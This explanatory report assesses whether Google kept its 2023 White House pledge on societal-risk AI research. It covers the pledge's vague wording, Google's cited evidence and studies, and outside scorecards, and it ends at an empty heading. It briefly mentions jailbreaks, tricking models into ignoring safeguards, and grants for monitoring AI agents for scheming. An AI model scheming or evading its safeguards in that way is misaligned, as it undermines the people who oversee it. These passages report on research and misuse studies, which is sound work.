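# Whether Google kept its 2023 White House pledge on societal-risk research

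## What did Google promise about research on societal risks?

In July 2023, Google and six other technology companies made eight voluntary promises about artificial intelligence to the administration of US President Joe Biden. The seventh was to prioritize research on the societal risks of AI, meaning harms to people and groups from its use, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Writers on AI policy often distinguish these harms from severe dangers like help with building weapons.

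Biden announced the commitments on July 21 at a White House meeting with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That day's White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), said the administration was also drafting an executive order and planned to pursue legislation. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, when the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

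Besides the research pledge, the companies promised to attack their own models in tests (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

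### The wording of the research pledge

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a short document, contains the detailed text. Its entry for the research pledge is a title and two sentences.

In the title, the companies promise to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", with harmful bias, discrimination and privacy as examples. The title doesn't specify what this research should take priority over. It could be research that makes models more capable, product work, or other kinds of safety research.

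In the next sentence, the companies "recognize the importance" of keeping AI systems from spreading bias and discriminating. They could acknowledge this without doing anything about it.

Only the last sentence has the form of an undertaking. In it the companies "commit generally" to five things:

- *Empowering trust and safety teams.* These are the staff who write and enforce a company's rules against harmful content and misuse. A company could give them more authority and money without carrying out a single study.
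- *Advancing AI safety research.* This is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on preventing serious harm, and it is the only one of the five items that mentions research. Assessors differ on whether it includes work on fairness. The commitment on red-teaming contains a similar promise, with two technical examples: interpretability (working out how a system reaches its decisions) and robustness against misuse. Someone who took those examples as a definition could accept the item as fulfilled with no work on discrimination at all.
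- *Advancing privacy.* Privacy is in the title too, but here a new product setting would count as well as a research program would.
- *Protecting children.* Nothing in the title corresponds to this.
- *Working proactively to manage the risks of AI.* Almost any safety measure fits.

The list of things that the companies commit to do omits bias and discrimination, the leading examples in the title, and doesn't mention giving the research priority. Someone who relied on the last sentence might never ask how much research Google does on bias, though that would be the main question for someone who relied on the title. Wang, Huang and colleagues, who scored all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, count this among the vaguest parts of the commitments.

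There is a fair case for holding Google to the title. The fact sheet, written for the press and the public, contains the title's promise almost word for word and omits trust and safety teams and children from that entry. It also says the companies "commit to rolling out AI that mitigates" these dangers, which the detailed text does not. That promise is about products, so a company could do a great deal of research on bias and still break it.

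### What the text leaves out

The research pledge contains no budget, staff numbers, baseline for measuring an increase, deadline, reporting duty, or penalty. Some of this is true of all eight commitments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) pointed out that the announcement had no terms on enforcement or compliance. But several of the other commitments name something specific that an outsider could look for, and the research pledge does not. Under the commitment on public reporting, companies must publish a report for each significant new model within scope, and the White House listed what the report should include, such as the model's effects on fairness and bias. Under the commitment on model weights, they must have a program for detecting insider threats.

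The missing baseline matters most in Google's case, because Google was already doing this kind of work. In its statement on signing, *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*, Google pointed to the AI Principles it had published in 2018, a governance team that reviews new systems for bias and privacy, and teams working on making systems "more ethical and fair". It said it was committed to continuing its work on safe and secure AI, but it did not restate the research pledge or announce any new program, money or posts for that research.

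Wang and colleagues note that the companies agreed to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting, so a company could keep its other promises, including the one on societal-risk research, without leaving any public evidence. In the same statement, Google went a little further than the White House text and promised "regular progress reports" on its work, though it did not say how often or on which subjects.

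### Scope and duration

Under the White House document, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier include OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Wang and colleagues report that when the second group of companies signed in September 2023, the administration changed the standard of comparison to the most advanced model of the company making the commitment.

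In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien found the explicit focus on frontier models notable. They also observed that the emphasis on safety and security makes national security prominent, whereas comparable documents often place it alongside privacy and fairness.

The clause, read literally, does not restrict the research pledge, which refers to "AI systems" rather than to particular models. Davis Wright Tremaine read it more broadly, as limiting all the commitments to the next generation of generative models. The research pledge makes little sense on that reading. People who study discrimination often study systems already in use, many of which are neither new nor generative. The fact sheet gives the example of algorithmic bias in home valuation, which requires no frontier model. Research also tends to apply to more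 than one model. A team may spend two years on a method for measuring bias before anyone knows which model the company will apply it to, and until then nobody could say whether the work was in scope.

The literal reading is therefore the better one. It is also more demanding for Google, because it covers the AI behind Search, Translate and Maps as well as the chatbots and their underlying models.

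The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The clause does not specify which country's regulations count or who decides whether they are similar enough. Laws could plausibly replace most of the eight commitments, such as those on model testing or labelling AI-generated images. A law requiring a company to prioritize a field of research is harder to imagine, and no US federal regulation does so, which leaves the research pledge with no obvious end under its own terms.

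### Legal force

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company makes it in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a commentary on the announcement by the law firm Kelley Drye, makes the fullest argument for applying Section 5 here. Senior officials of each company affirmed the commitments at the White House, and some companies, including Google, repeated the message on their websites. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programs, such as Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two former arrangements for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. In such cases it considers the overall impression on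 a reasonable consumer, so vague wording is not a complete defence. State authorities have nearly identical powers.

The same commentary concedes that words like "prioritizing" leave room for interpretation. It lists testing and public reporting as examples of promises that the FTC could act on at once, but not the research pledge. That omission seems right. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* summarizes deception as requiring a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC would have to show that Google did not prioritize the research, with no baseline to measure from, and then that the difference mattered to people who use its products.

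On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which AI products are not exempt from Section 5, but it focuses on companies that steer their systems' outputs away from what consumers expect for undisclosed reasons. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, sees the FTC's approach as part of the Trump administration's aim of limiting enforcement theories that may impede AI innovation while keeping the power to police deceptive practices. A case over the research pledge is still legally possible but looks unlikely.

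### The pledge after January 2025

The 2023 commitments remained in place after President Donald Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI, which he did within hours of returning to office in January 2025, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The order had built on the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), but it directed federal agencies, whereas the commitments are the companies' own statements. Wang and colleagues write that the commitments "were not undone". The repeal also did not remove any system for supervising them, because the Biden administration had never set one up. The companies had said the commitments would last until regulation arrived, so the withdrawal of federal rules gives them no reason to treat the promises as expired.

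The political pressure changed after the November 2024 election. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* then asked all sixteen signatories whether they would stick to the commitments. Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia indicated that they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article contains no reply from Google. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution predicted that bias mitigation would not be "top of mind" for the new administration. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies would probably keep investing in many of the areas covered, with or without the commitments.

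Google answered shortly afterwards, on January 17, 2025, three days before the inauguration. It sent an account of its progress on each of the eight commitments to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University. In the email, which the Brennan Center (2025) published, Google wrote under the research pledge that it had "continued our commitment to sharing our research on AI's benefits and risks". Sharing research is a smaller commitment than prioritizing it, but the reply shows that Google still regarded the pledge as its own.

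Google's later statements concern a different promise. In spring 2025 it released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) described as a breach of the commitment on public reporting. A spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". In August, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said that it was fulfilling its public commitments, but named only those that companies had agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google did not argue in either case that the White House promises had lapsed with the Biden administration. Since then, neither Google nor the Trump administration appears to have commented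 publicly on the research pledge specifically.

### Three tests

People who ask whether Google kept the pledge may be asking whether it did relevant research, whether it prioritized that research, or whether the pledge changed what it did. Each question requires different evidence.

Whether Google did the research is the easiest question to settle. The evidence is public work dated after July 21, 2023, such as papers, datasets, software tools and grants, on bias, discrimination, privacy and similar harms. A company of Google's size could meet this standard with a handful of papers. Classifying the work is harder. For example, a study of whether a model can help with cyberattacks is AI safety research, so it counts under the last sentence of the pledge, but it has little to do with the pledge's title.

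Whether Google prioritized research on societal risks depends on how much money, staff and computing time it gave that research compared with competing uses, and how the proportion changed after 2023. A list of papers cannot establish this. If a company published 50 papers on fairness in one year and 60 the next while its total research output doubled, it would have done more fairness research but given it a smaller share. Companies seldom publish figures on how they divide their resources, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as what happened to the teams that do the work, whether they kept their staff in a reorganization, and whether a finding about bias ever delayed a product. These signs can mislead. A fall in published papers, for instance, may only mean that the company has become more secretive.

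It is hardest to show that the pledge caused Google to do something it would not have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose what they did under each commitment partly for this reason. Good evidence would be a budget or research plan that Google changed after July 2023, with a record of the reason. Timing alone proves little, because Google was also under pressure from European legislation and competition between AI companies in the same months. Comparing Google with a company that did not sign does not help much either. FedScoop noted that Elon Musk's company xAI was never publicly identified as a signatory, but xAI was new in 2023 and resembles Google in few respects. The same article observed that the companies were likely to be working on many of the areas in the commitments anyway.

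The pledge requires Google to research societal risks and to prioritize that research, but not to change what it was already doing. If Google already put this research ahead of other work in July 2023, it could keep its promise by carrying on as before. The pledge would then have changed nothing, which would count against it as public policy but not against Google.

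## What has Google cited as keeping the pledge?

The earliest account of Google's work on the 2023 commitments is Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, a short document that lists work under each of the eight promises in order. It is undated, but was probably written between September 11 and October 25, 2023. It says the White House event took place "in July", which suggests 2023, and it lists the Digital Futures Project, a grant program Google launched on September 11. It does not list the AI Safety Fund, which Google and three other companies announced on October 25, though an omission is weak evidence.

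### What Google listed under the research pledge

In the document's text, the headings for public reporting, the research pledge and society's greatest challenges come one after another, and a single list follows. A reader has to match items to promises by their order and subject. The list begins with reports on what models can do and lessons from red-teaming, which fit public reporting. It ends with cancer screening, flood forecasts and nuclear fusion, which fit society's challenges. The items in the middle fit the research pledge:

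- *Published research.* Google wrote that it was "committed to sharing ongoing research into AI's benefits and risks", with a link to the responsible-AI listing in its publications database.
- *Trust and safety work.* Google described what it does when it launches generative AI products: it sets policies, runs safety tests, reduces risks related to bias, discrimination and privacy, and analyzes user feedback.
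- *The Digital Futures Project.* This program gives grants to think tanks and academic institutions for research and dialogue about AI and society.

Google's January 2025 email to the Brennan Center supports this match, because its entry for the research pledge describes sharing research in almost the same words.

None of this material identifies a specific study, dataset or finding. The link opens a searchable list of papers, many of them older than the pledge, with no indication of which ones count toward it.

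The item on trust and safety repeats, nearly word for word, a passage from the document's introduction to Google's safety work. It only loosely fits the part of the pledge about empowering trust and safety teams, since Google did not mention any new authority, staff or money for them. Most people would call the work it describes product testing. That work could contribute to research if Google published the results of its bias tests in a form others could learn from, but the item contains no results.

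Of the work Google cited, only the Digital Futures Project clearly began after the pledge, about seven weeks later. Google openly said that the commitments built on work it had started in 2014.

Under its separate commitment on red-teaming, Google listed fairness tests in several languages and a dedicated AI Red Team whose subjects include "bias and other societal risks". A generous reader could count these towards the research pledge, although they again test Google's own systems.

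### Who pays for the outside research, and what it covers

Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, pays for the Digital Futures grants. The fund started with $20 million, according to Axios' *Google pledges $20 million for responsible AI fund* (2023). *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI* (Gosselink, 2023) lists the ten initial recipients, which were mostly US policy institutes, such as the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the R Street Institute. They also included a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies work, and the Leadership Conference Education Fund, which is part of a civil rights coalition. Of the ten, the Education Fund is the most closely connected to the issue of discrimination.

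The $20 million was for a broad set of questions. Gosselink, a director at Google.org, mentioned fairness and bias among the problems AI raises, but her examples of what the fund would support were global security, jobs and the economy, and AI governance. These were only examples, and a think tank that studies AI and jobs might well look at discrimination in hiring. Still, Google did not set aside any of the money for research on bias or privacy, and the announcement does not list each recipient's share.

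Later grants moved further from the title of the pledge. Near the end of 2023, Google added groups in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, and wrote in *6 nonprofits shaping AI policy* that local researchers should lead the study of risks. In April 2026, Google.org added $15 million, which brought the total to more than $35 million. In *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*, Johnson (2026) listed three new themes: work and the economy, innovation and infrastructure, and security and governance. The infrastructure theme covers AI's energy needs and how AI can make a country more competitive. Research on these topics is about AI and society, but it is hard to describe as research on societal risks.

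The AI Safety Fund is a separate program that Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI set up through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. Its funders were the four companies, two foundations and the philanthropists Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The total was over $10 million, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* has no breakdown, so Google's share is unclear. At the start, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation had not yet formally committed its part, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023).

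The fund pays independent researchers at universities, research institutes and startups, mainly to develop better tests for dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the first grants in April 2024, which were for evaluations, red-teaming and benchmarks. In December 2025, a further 11 recipients shared more than $5 million after a competition with over 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists their projects, which include using AI to detect biological threats, evaluating the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate computers, and monitoring agents for signs of scheming. No project title mentions bias, discrimination or privacy.

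The fund supports AI safety research, so it fits the last sentence of the research pledge. But when the companies announced it, they called it an important part of fulfilling a different commitment, to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. Counting it under the research pledge would give Google credit that it did not claim at the time.

The fund has also become less independent of the companies whose models it pays independent researchers to study. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced it was closing. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum, the companies' industry body, has managed the money directly since then and will spend what remains on narrow projects.

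### The 300 papers

Google's best-known figure for its work in this field is "more than 300 papers", which readers can easily mistake for a count of its work since the pledge.

Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (May 2024) reported that the company's researchers had published more than 300 papers on responsible AI since 2012, an average of about 25 a year. More than eleven of those years came before the pledge. The papers covered a broad range of topics, including user perceptions of AI, data protection and adversarial testing.

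Nine months later, Google gave the figure without a starting date. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) gives a total of "300+" research papers on AI responsibility and safety in a summary of outcomes "to date". The accompanying blog post, *Responsible AI*, refers to highlights from "some of the over 300 research papers our teams have published", which could be misread as one year's output. The 2025 report lists several papers published since the earlier report, so the figure is a rounded minimum that Google did not update. It does not show whether Google's rate of publication rose or fell after July 2023.

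The 2025 report gives some indication of what the research covers, because it includes a selection of 19 recent publications. One title mentions bias and one mentions privacy. Several others deal with related questions, such as how people from different groups disagree about whether an AI-generated image is harmful. The selection also includes the technical report for Imagen 3, an image generator, and an essay about AI's opportunities for science. Google's "Responsible AI" category is therefore much wider than societal risks and includes some work that is not risk research.

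In April 2025, Google reported to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development on how it applies a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI from the G7 group of large economies. One question was how the company advances research on subjects that include bias and fairness. Google (2025) answered with the 300 papers and a list of research areas, among them "health equity and bias, and privacy", with links to studies. Google had published a very similar list in its February report, without being asked about bias, and that list included privacy but not bias.

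Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives no paper count. It describes research on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), robots, AI agents, cyberattacks, factual accuracy, mental health and children, but no study of bias or discrimination. It covers privacy mostly by describing product controls, such as letting people choose whether to connect their data to the Gemini app.

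### Evidence of compliance and ordinary publicity

Google cited only a small part of this material as proof that it was keeping the pledge. The clearest cases are the "Fulfilling" document and the January 2025 email. In early 2024, Google's *How we’re partnering with the industry, governments and civil society* also said the company had made "significant progress toward living up to our commitments", but it listed no research.

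The 2024 report mentions the White House commitments once, in a passage about working with governments, and does not connect them to the 300 papers. The 2025 and 2026 reports do not mention the commitments. Google wrote its April 2025 answers for the G7 code.

The later research can still count toward the pledge, which doesn't require Google to label its work. A study of bias helps keep a promise to do such research whether or not anyone at Google had the promise in mind. But the lack of labels limits what a reader can infer about motive. Google had published yearly reports on its AI principles since 2019, so another one is not evidence that the pledge had an effect.

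### What the research did

Work published after the pledge may have begun before it. In the 2024 report, Google listed as recent progress its use of a privacy technique to train models for its phone keyboard in more than seven languages. Google deployed the models in February 2024, but the paper behind them appeared in May 2023, two months before the pledge. The studies below cover bias, privacy and misuse, and for each, the age of the underlying work matters as much as the result.

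**Bias in medical answers.** The bias study that Google cited in its G7 report is *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases in Large Language Models*, by Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024). They looked for answers that could worsen health inequalities from Med-PaLM 2, a Google language model that answers medical questions. They assembled seven sets of questions designed to provoke biased replies. Some questions come in pairs that differ in a detail such as the patient's race or sex, so raters can see whether the answer changes when it should not.

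Physicians, health equity specialists and ordinary consumers, 806 people in all, then gave the answers more than 17,000 ratings. They looked for problems such as stereotyped language, information that is wrong for some groups, and failure to challenge a prejudiced assumption in the question. The health equity specialists tended to report bias more often than the physicians did, which suggests that a company relying on physicians alone would miss some of it.

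The study tested one model in one field, and raters often disagreed with each other. The researchers also cautioned that their method cannot establish whether using such a system would make healthcare fairer. The method is for finding bias, which Google would still have to remove.

Part of this work is older than the pledge. Google researchers had already tested Med-PaLM 2 on adversarial questions about health equity when they introduced it in a May 2023 paper. The larger study, published in 2024, continued that work and made a real contribution to research on bias.

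**Privacy in model training.** Language models sometimes memorize passages from their training data, which may include personal details. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from the start with differential privacy. This technique limits how much any single example can influence the model and adds random noise during training.

The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon, with smaller values giving stronger protection. For VaultGemma it is at most 2. If someone trained the model twice, once with a particular passage in the data and once without it, the probability of any given outcome could differ by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a very small extra allowance. That is a worst-case limit. In a practical test, the team gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages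 from its training data and detected no cases in which it reproduced the next 50.

The protection lowers VaultGemma's performance to about that of ordinary models from five years earlier, so few companies would choose it for a leading chatbot. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person, so the model can still learn facts about someone if they appear in many different passages.

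Google researchers helped develop this way of training neural networks in 2016, seven years before the pledge, but the model is new. Google released it in September 2025 but left it out of the progress report it published five months later. The reports are evidently an incomplete record of the company's work, so the absence of bias studies from the 2026 edition does not prove that Google had stopped producing them.

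The privacy study that Google did highlight in 2025 addresses a different problem. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi et al., 2024) examines AI assistants that fill in web forms for people. An assistant with access to someone's email may be able to see their medical history, which belongs on a form for a doctor but not on one for a restaurant booking. The study compared the assistants' choices with human judgments about what each form needed. Prompting models to reason about whether the information suited the context produced strong results. But form-filling is a narrow test, and an assistant that negotiates or writes messages could reveal information in many other ways.

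**Misuse of generative AI.** *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, collects about 200 reported incidents from January 2023 to March 2024 and sorts them by tactic and goal. It separates attacks on AI systems, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, from harmful uses of a system's normal abilities.

The second group made up about nine in ten cases. Impersonating real people and fabricating evidence were common, and the usual aims were to influence public opinion, commit fraud or make money. Most of this required little technical skill. The finding matters for the pledge because it points to everyday harms that tests for rare and extreme capabilities would miss. Google wrote in its 2025 report that research on misuse contributes to how it evaluates its own models.

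The study cannot show how common each kind of misuse is, because the incidents came largely from media coverage. Journalists are more likely to report a fake video of a politician than a scam that costs a pensioner $300, and many victims never tell anyone. The collection also ends in March 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

The data start before the pledge and end eight months after it. The team must therefore have finished the analysis after Google signed, but the dates do not show when the team began it or whether the pledge influenced it.

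## How did outside assessors judge Google?

Wang and colleagues published the most detailed outside assessment of the 2023 commitments in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on AI ethics. They scored all sixteen signatories, and only Google got a perfect score on the research pledge. The average was 55%. But none of Google's points depended on research into bias or discrimination, the leading examples in the pledge's title.

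### How the scoring worked

The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no test of whether a company had met part of a commitment. A company got a point for each indicator if its own published material contained enough evidence. The researchers ignored journalism, leaks and outside analysis. They thought this was fairer because companies could then control their scores by deciding what to publish. They stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024.

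They read each company's main documents, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts, and used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more. They asked it what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023". That period began more than six months before Google signed, so a company could earn a point for something it was already doing when it made the promise.

Two of the authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four authors settled the rest together. The paper describes the 75.6% rate as substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would agree about half the time, so the rate is roughly midway between guessing and perfect agreement. The authors attribute the disagreements largely to the vague wording of the commitments and to uneven detail in the companies' documents. They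 single out the research pledge as the clearest case of vague wording, so its scores are probably among the less certain.

Google met 23 of the 30 indicators across all eight commitments. Its score of 76.7% ranked third, after OpenAI (83.3%) and Anthropic (80.0%), and was well above the average of about 53%. The text of a longer version of the paper lists Google's score as 80%, but the individual scores in that version add up to 77%.

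All seven points Google missed were for other commitments. For example, the researchers found no information about how Google secures the weights of its Gemini models. They also noted that Google described outside testing of Gemini without reporting the results.

### What earned Google its four points

Wang and colleagues divided the research pledge into four indicators, and their appendices give the criteria and the evidence for each.

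| Indicator | What a company had to show | What the researchers accepted from Google |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | A named team with the resources and authority to deal with risks such as bias and misinformation | The team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before products launch |
| Advance AI safety research | Research or research tools for building safeguards and testing safety | Google regularly publishes and funds AI safety research |
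| Advance privacy | Work to reduce privacy risks from the output of language models or from stored user data | Google does research on privacy in AI |
| Protect children | Partnerships, services or tools to combat child sexual abuse material | Partnerships with two nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human |

Google scored one point higher than the next companies because it earned the point for its trust and safety team. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce each earned the other three points but not this one. Inflection, the only other company to earn it, did so because its safety team had the authority to block malicious users.

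The researchers were strict with the companies that did not earn the point. Microsoft had a council on responsible AI, and Amazon trained its employees to think about fairness and privacy, but the researchers found no evidence that either company had empowered a trust and safety team. Google's evidence was better, since a team that reviews products before launch has at least some influence over them. But the evidence cited for Google covers only the team's role in reviews, and the detailed criteria require both resources and authority, although the paper's main text would accept either.

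The evidence for the point that separated Google from its competitors came from two of Google's own documents, its 2023 update on its AI principles and "Fulfilling", in which it argued that it had complied. The practice was probably not new, since Google had mentioned similar reviews in its statement when it signed the pledge.

For AI safety research, Wang and colleagues cited two Google publications, one about designing AI for privacy and one introducing the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy for handling dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models. They could easily have found more, given how much Google publishes, but the indicator is yes-or-no, so a company gets the same point for one suitable paper as for many.

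Privacy is the only subject in the pledge's title that has its own indicator. Google earned that point for research, while Microsoft earned it for software tools and Meta for a guide to privacy in generative AI and for expanding its privacy teams. Under the criteria for protecting children, a company gets no credit for paying outsiders to study child sexual abuse material.

### Why fairness research earned nothing

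The scoring leaves out some relevant research, as Adobe's result shows. Wang and colleagues cited a survey of bias and fairness in large language models as evidence of Adobe's research. The survey's topic closely matches the title of the research pledge, but they gave Adobe no point for it, explaining that "we do not consider this as AI safety research". No other indicator under the pledge covered the survey, so Adobe received one point out of four, for detecting and blocking known images of child abuse.

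Apple did get the point for safety research, and the paper cited for it is about making language models produce less toxic text. That case differs little from Adobe's, because insults aimed at an ethnic group are both toxic and biased, and a method that reduces one problem may well reduce the other. Someone who counted fairness as part of AI safety, as some researchers do, would have scored Adobe differently on the same evidence.

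The assessors wanted every indicator to be an excerpt from the White House commitments, so that they would not judge companies against promises nobody had made. The pledge's last sentence does not mention bias, so by that standard leaving bias out is defensible.

But they took their indicator for internal red-teaming from the title of the first commitment, and several of their indicators for public reporting from the title of the sixth. The same approach to the research pledge would have added a fifth indicator to their four, for whether a company prioritizes research on societal risks, including bias and discrimination. The paper does not explain why it is missing. One likely reason is that the assessors wanted tests they could decide from public documents, and companies rarely publish how they rank their research.

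The assessors could have used an easier test, such as whether a company publishes any research on bias. Google would almost certainly have passed because of its 2024 study of bias in medical answers. Leaving out bias research therefore does little to inflate Google's score as a measure of whether it did the research. The omission matters much more if the score is used to judge whether Google prioritized that research, because a company could have stopped all its work on bias and kept its four points.

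The study also covers bias under a different pledge, the one on public reporting. Google earned a point there because its technical report on Gemini includes evaluations of societal risks, which provide useful information about that one family of models.

### Credit without penalties

Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for helpful steps even when other conduct worked against the same goal. They cite Meta, which got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

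The researchers were this lenient because the White House had not defined what would count as protecting children or advancing privacy. Any penalty would have depended on their own view of how to weigh one practice against another, so they chose a minimum standard that they could defend and apply equally to every company.

Bad news could therefore hardly affect Google's score. If Google had cut a team that studies discrimination, the cut would not have cancelled a point the company had earned for other work. The researchers would probably not have counted the cut, since they did not use press reports and companies seldom announce such cuts. A score built this way can confirm that a company made some effort, but it is a poor way to detect cutbacks.

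The assessors acknowledged that yes-or-no indicators can leave out valuable information, and they published their evidence so that others could score it differently. They also questioned "whether such high-level commitments are meaningful", because the research pledge was vague and a company's conduct as a whole is difficult to judge. That doubt is mainly about the pledge, but it also limits what a perfect score on it can mean.

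The assessors were also wary of companies that declare their own promises fulfilled. They list Google among eight companies that have published material about their conduct under the commitments, but the specific claims they dispute are Meta's and Salesforce's. They recommend Anthropic's web page as a better model because it lists each commitment beside the corresponding actions. Google's "Fulfilling" document uses a merged list, which makes it harder to check.

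### A "Very good" from MIT Technology Review

An earlier assessment was also favorable. In July 2024, a year after the first companies signed the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä reviewed them for MIT Technology Review in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* The magazine's verdict on the research pledge was "Very good".

The verdict was on the signatories as a group, so it cannot show whether Google did more or less than the others. As Wang and colleagues describe the article, Heikkilä asked the seven original companies what they had done about each commitment, and all except Inflection replied. Outside researchers added comments.

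MIT Technology Review also called the commitment easy to meet. Most of the companies already had large research laboratories when they signed, so the favorable verdict is weak evidence that the pledge changed anything.

The article included a more serious objection from critics, who worried that the focus on safety research was drawing attention and resources away from more immediate harms such as discrimination. If they are right, the research pledge contains a conflict, because a company could advance AI safety research, as the pledge's last sentence requires, by taking resources from the research named in its title. If Google moved ten people from studying bias in image search to testing whether Gemini can help with cyberattacks, its score from Wang and colleagues would not fall, and it would have stronger evidence for the safety research point. People who care mainly about discrimination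 would say that Google had moved further from its promise.

The magazine's verdict and the later scores are not fully independent, though Wang and colleagues report that their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's. Rishi Bommasani, one of the scoring study's four authors, also advised on the magazine's article, and the study's acknowledgments thank Heikkilä for discussions. The magazine relied on replies to a journalist and the study on published documents, but in both cases most of the evidence came from the companies.

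Some people quoted in the press that month were less satisfied with the commitments as a whole. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI and democracy at the University of Michigan, saw some good practice but told MIT Technology Review that the United States needed regulation to protect people's rights, according to *Hickok*, the university's notice about the article (Hindi, 2024).

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, another one-year review, did not assess the research pledge separately. Its summary of the commitments mentions safety research but not bias, discrimination or privacy. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the scorecard AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often implementing them weakly. His example was the rewards companies offer outsiders for finding flaws. Google's program technically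 met the commitment but excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards.

Google could comply with the research pledge in the same minimal way, and this would be harder to spot. Anyone can see what Google has excluded from a reward program by reading its rules, but outsiders cannot see which research projects the company turned down. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, made a related complaint to Transformer that companies said they had done red-teaming, but outsiders did not know the results or exactly what the companies had tested for.

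### Scorecards for other promises

Several better-known assessments of Google concern different promises or broader questions of safety, and people sometimes cite them as if they settled this one.

*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023) compared six companies' published policies with 42 practices newly recommended by the British government. It did not assess whether Google had kept the pledge it had made at the White House three months earlier.

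The most recent large scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Experts rate companies on safety and security for the index. Google DeepMind received a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists its score as 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4, behind Anthropic at 2.66 and OpenAI at 2.28.

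The C in 2026 is consistent with the perfect score for 2024 because the index grades a company's overall safety practices, while Wang and colleagues checked for minimum evidence on the parts of one commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute also found the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. The 2024 scores may therefore no longer describe the industry, but this finding does not establish that Google reduced its research on bias or privacy.

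The 2025 dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report was about the separate commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues had given Google six of seven points for public reporting, but their evidence predated the model's release. For a time, the delay kept people from seeing how Google had tested a model they were already using. The delay is not evidence of whether Google's researchers were studying bias more or less than before.

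## Did research on bias and privacy become a priority at Google?

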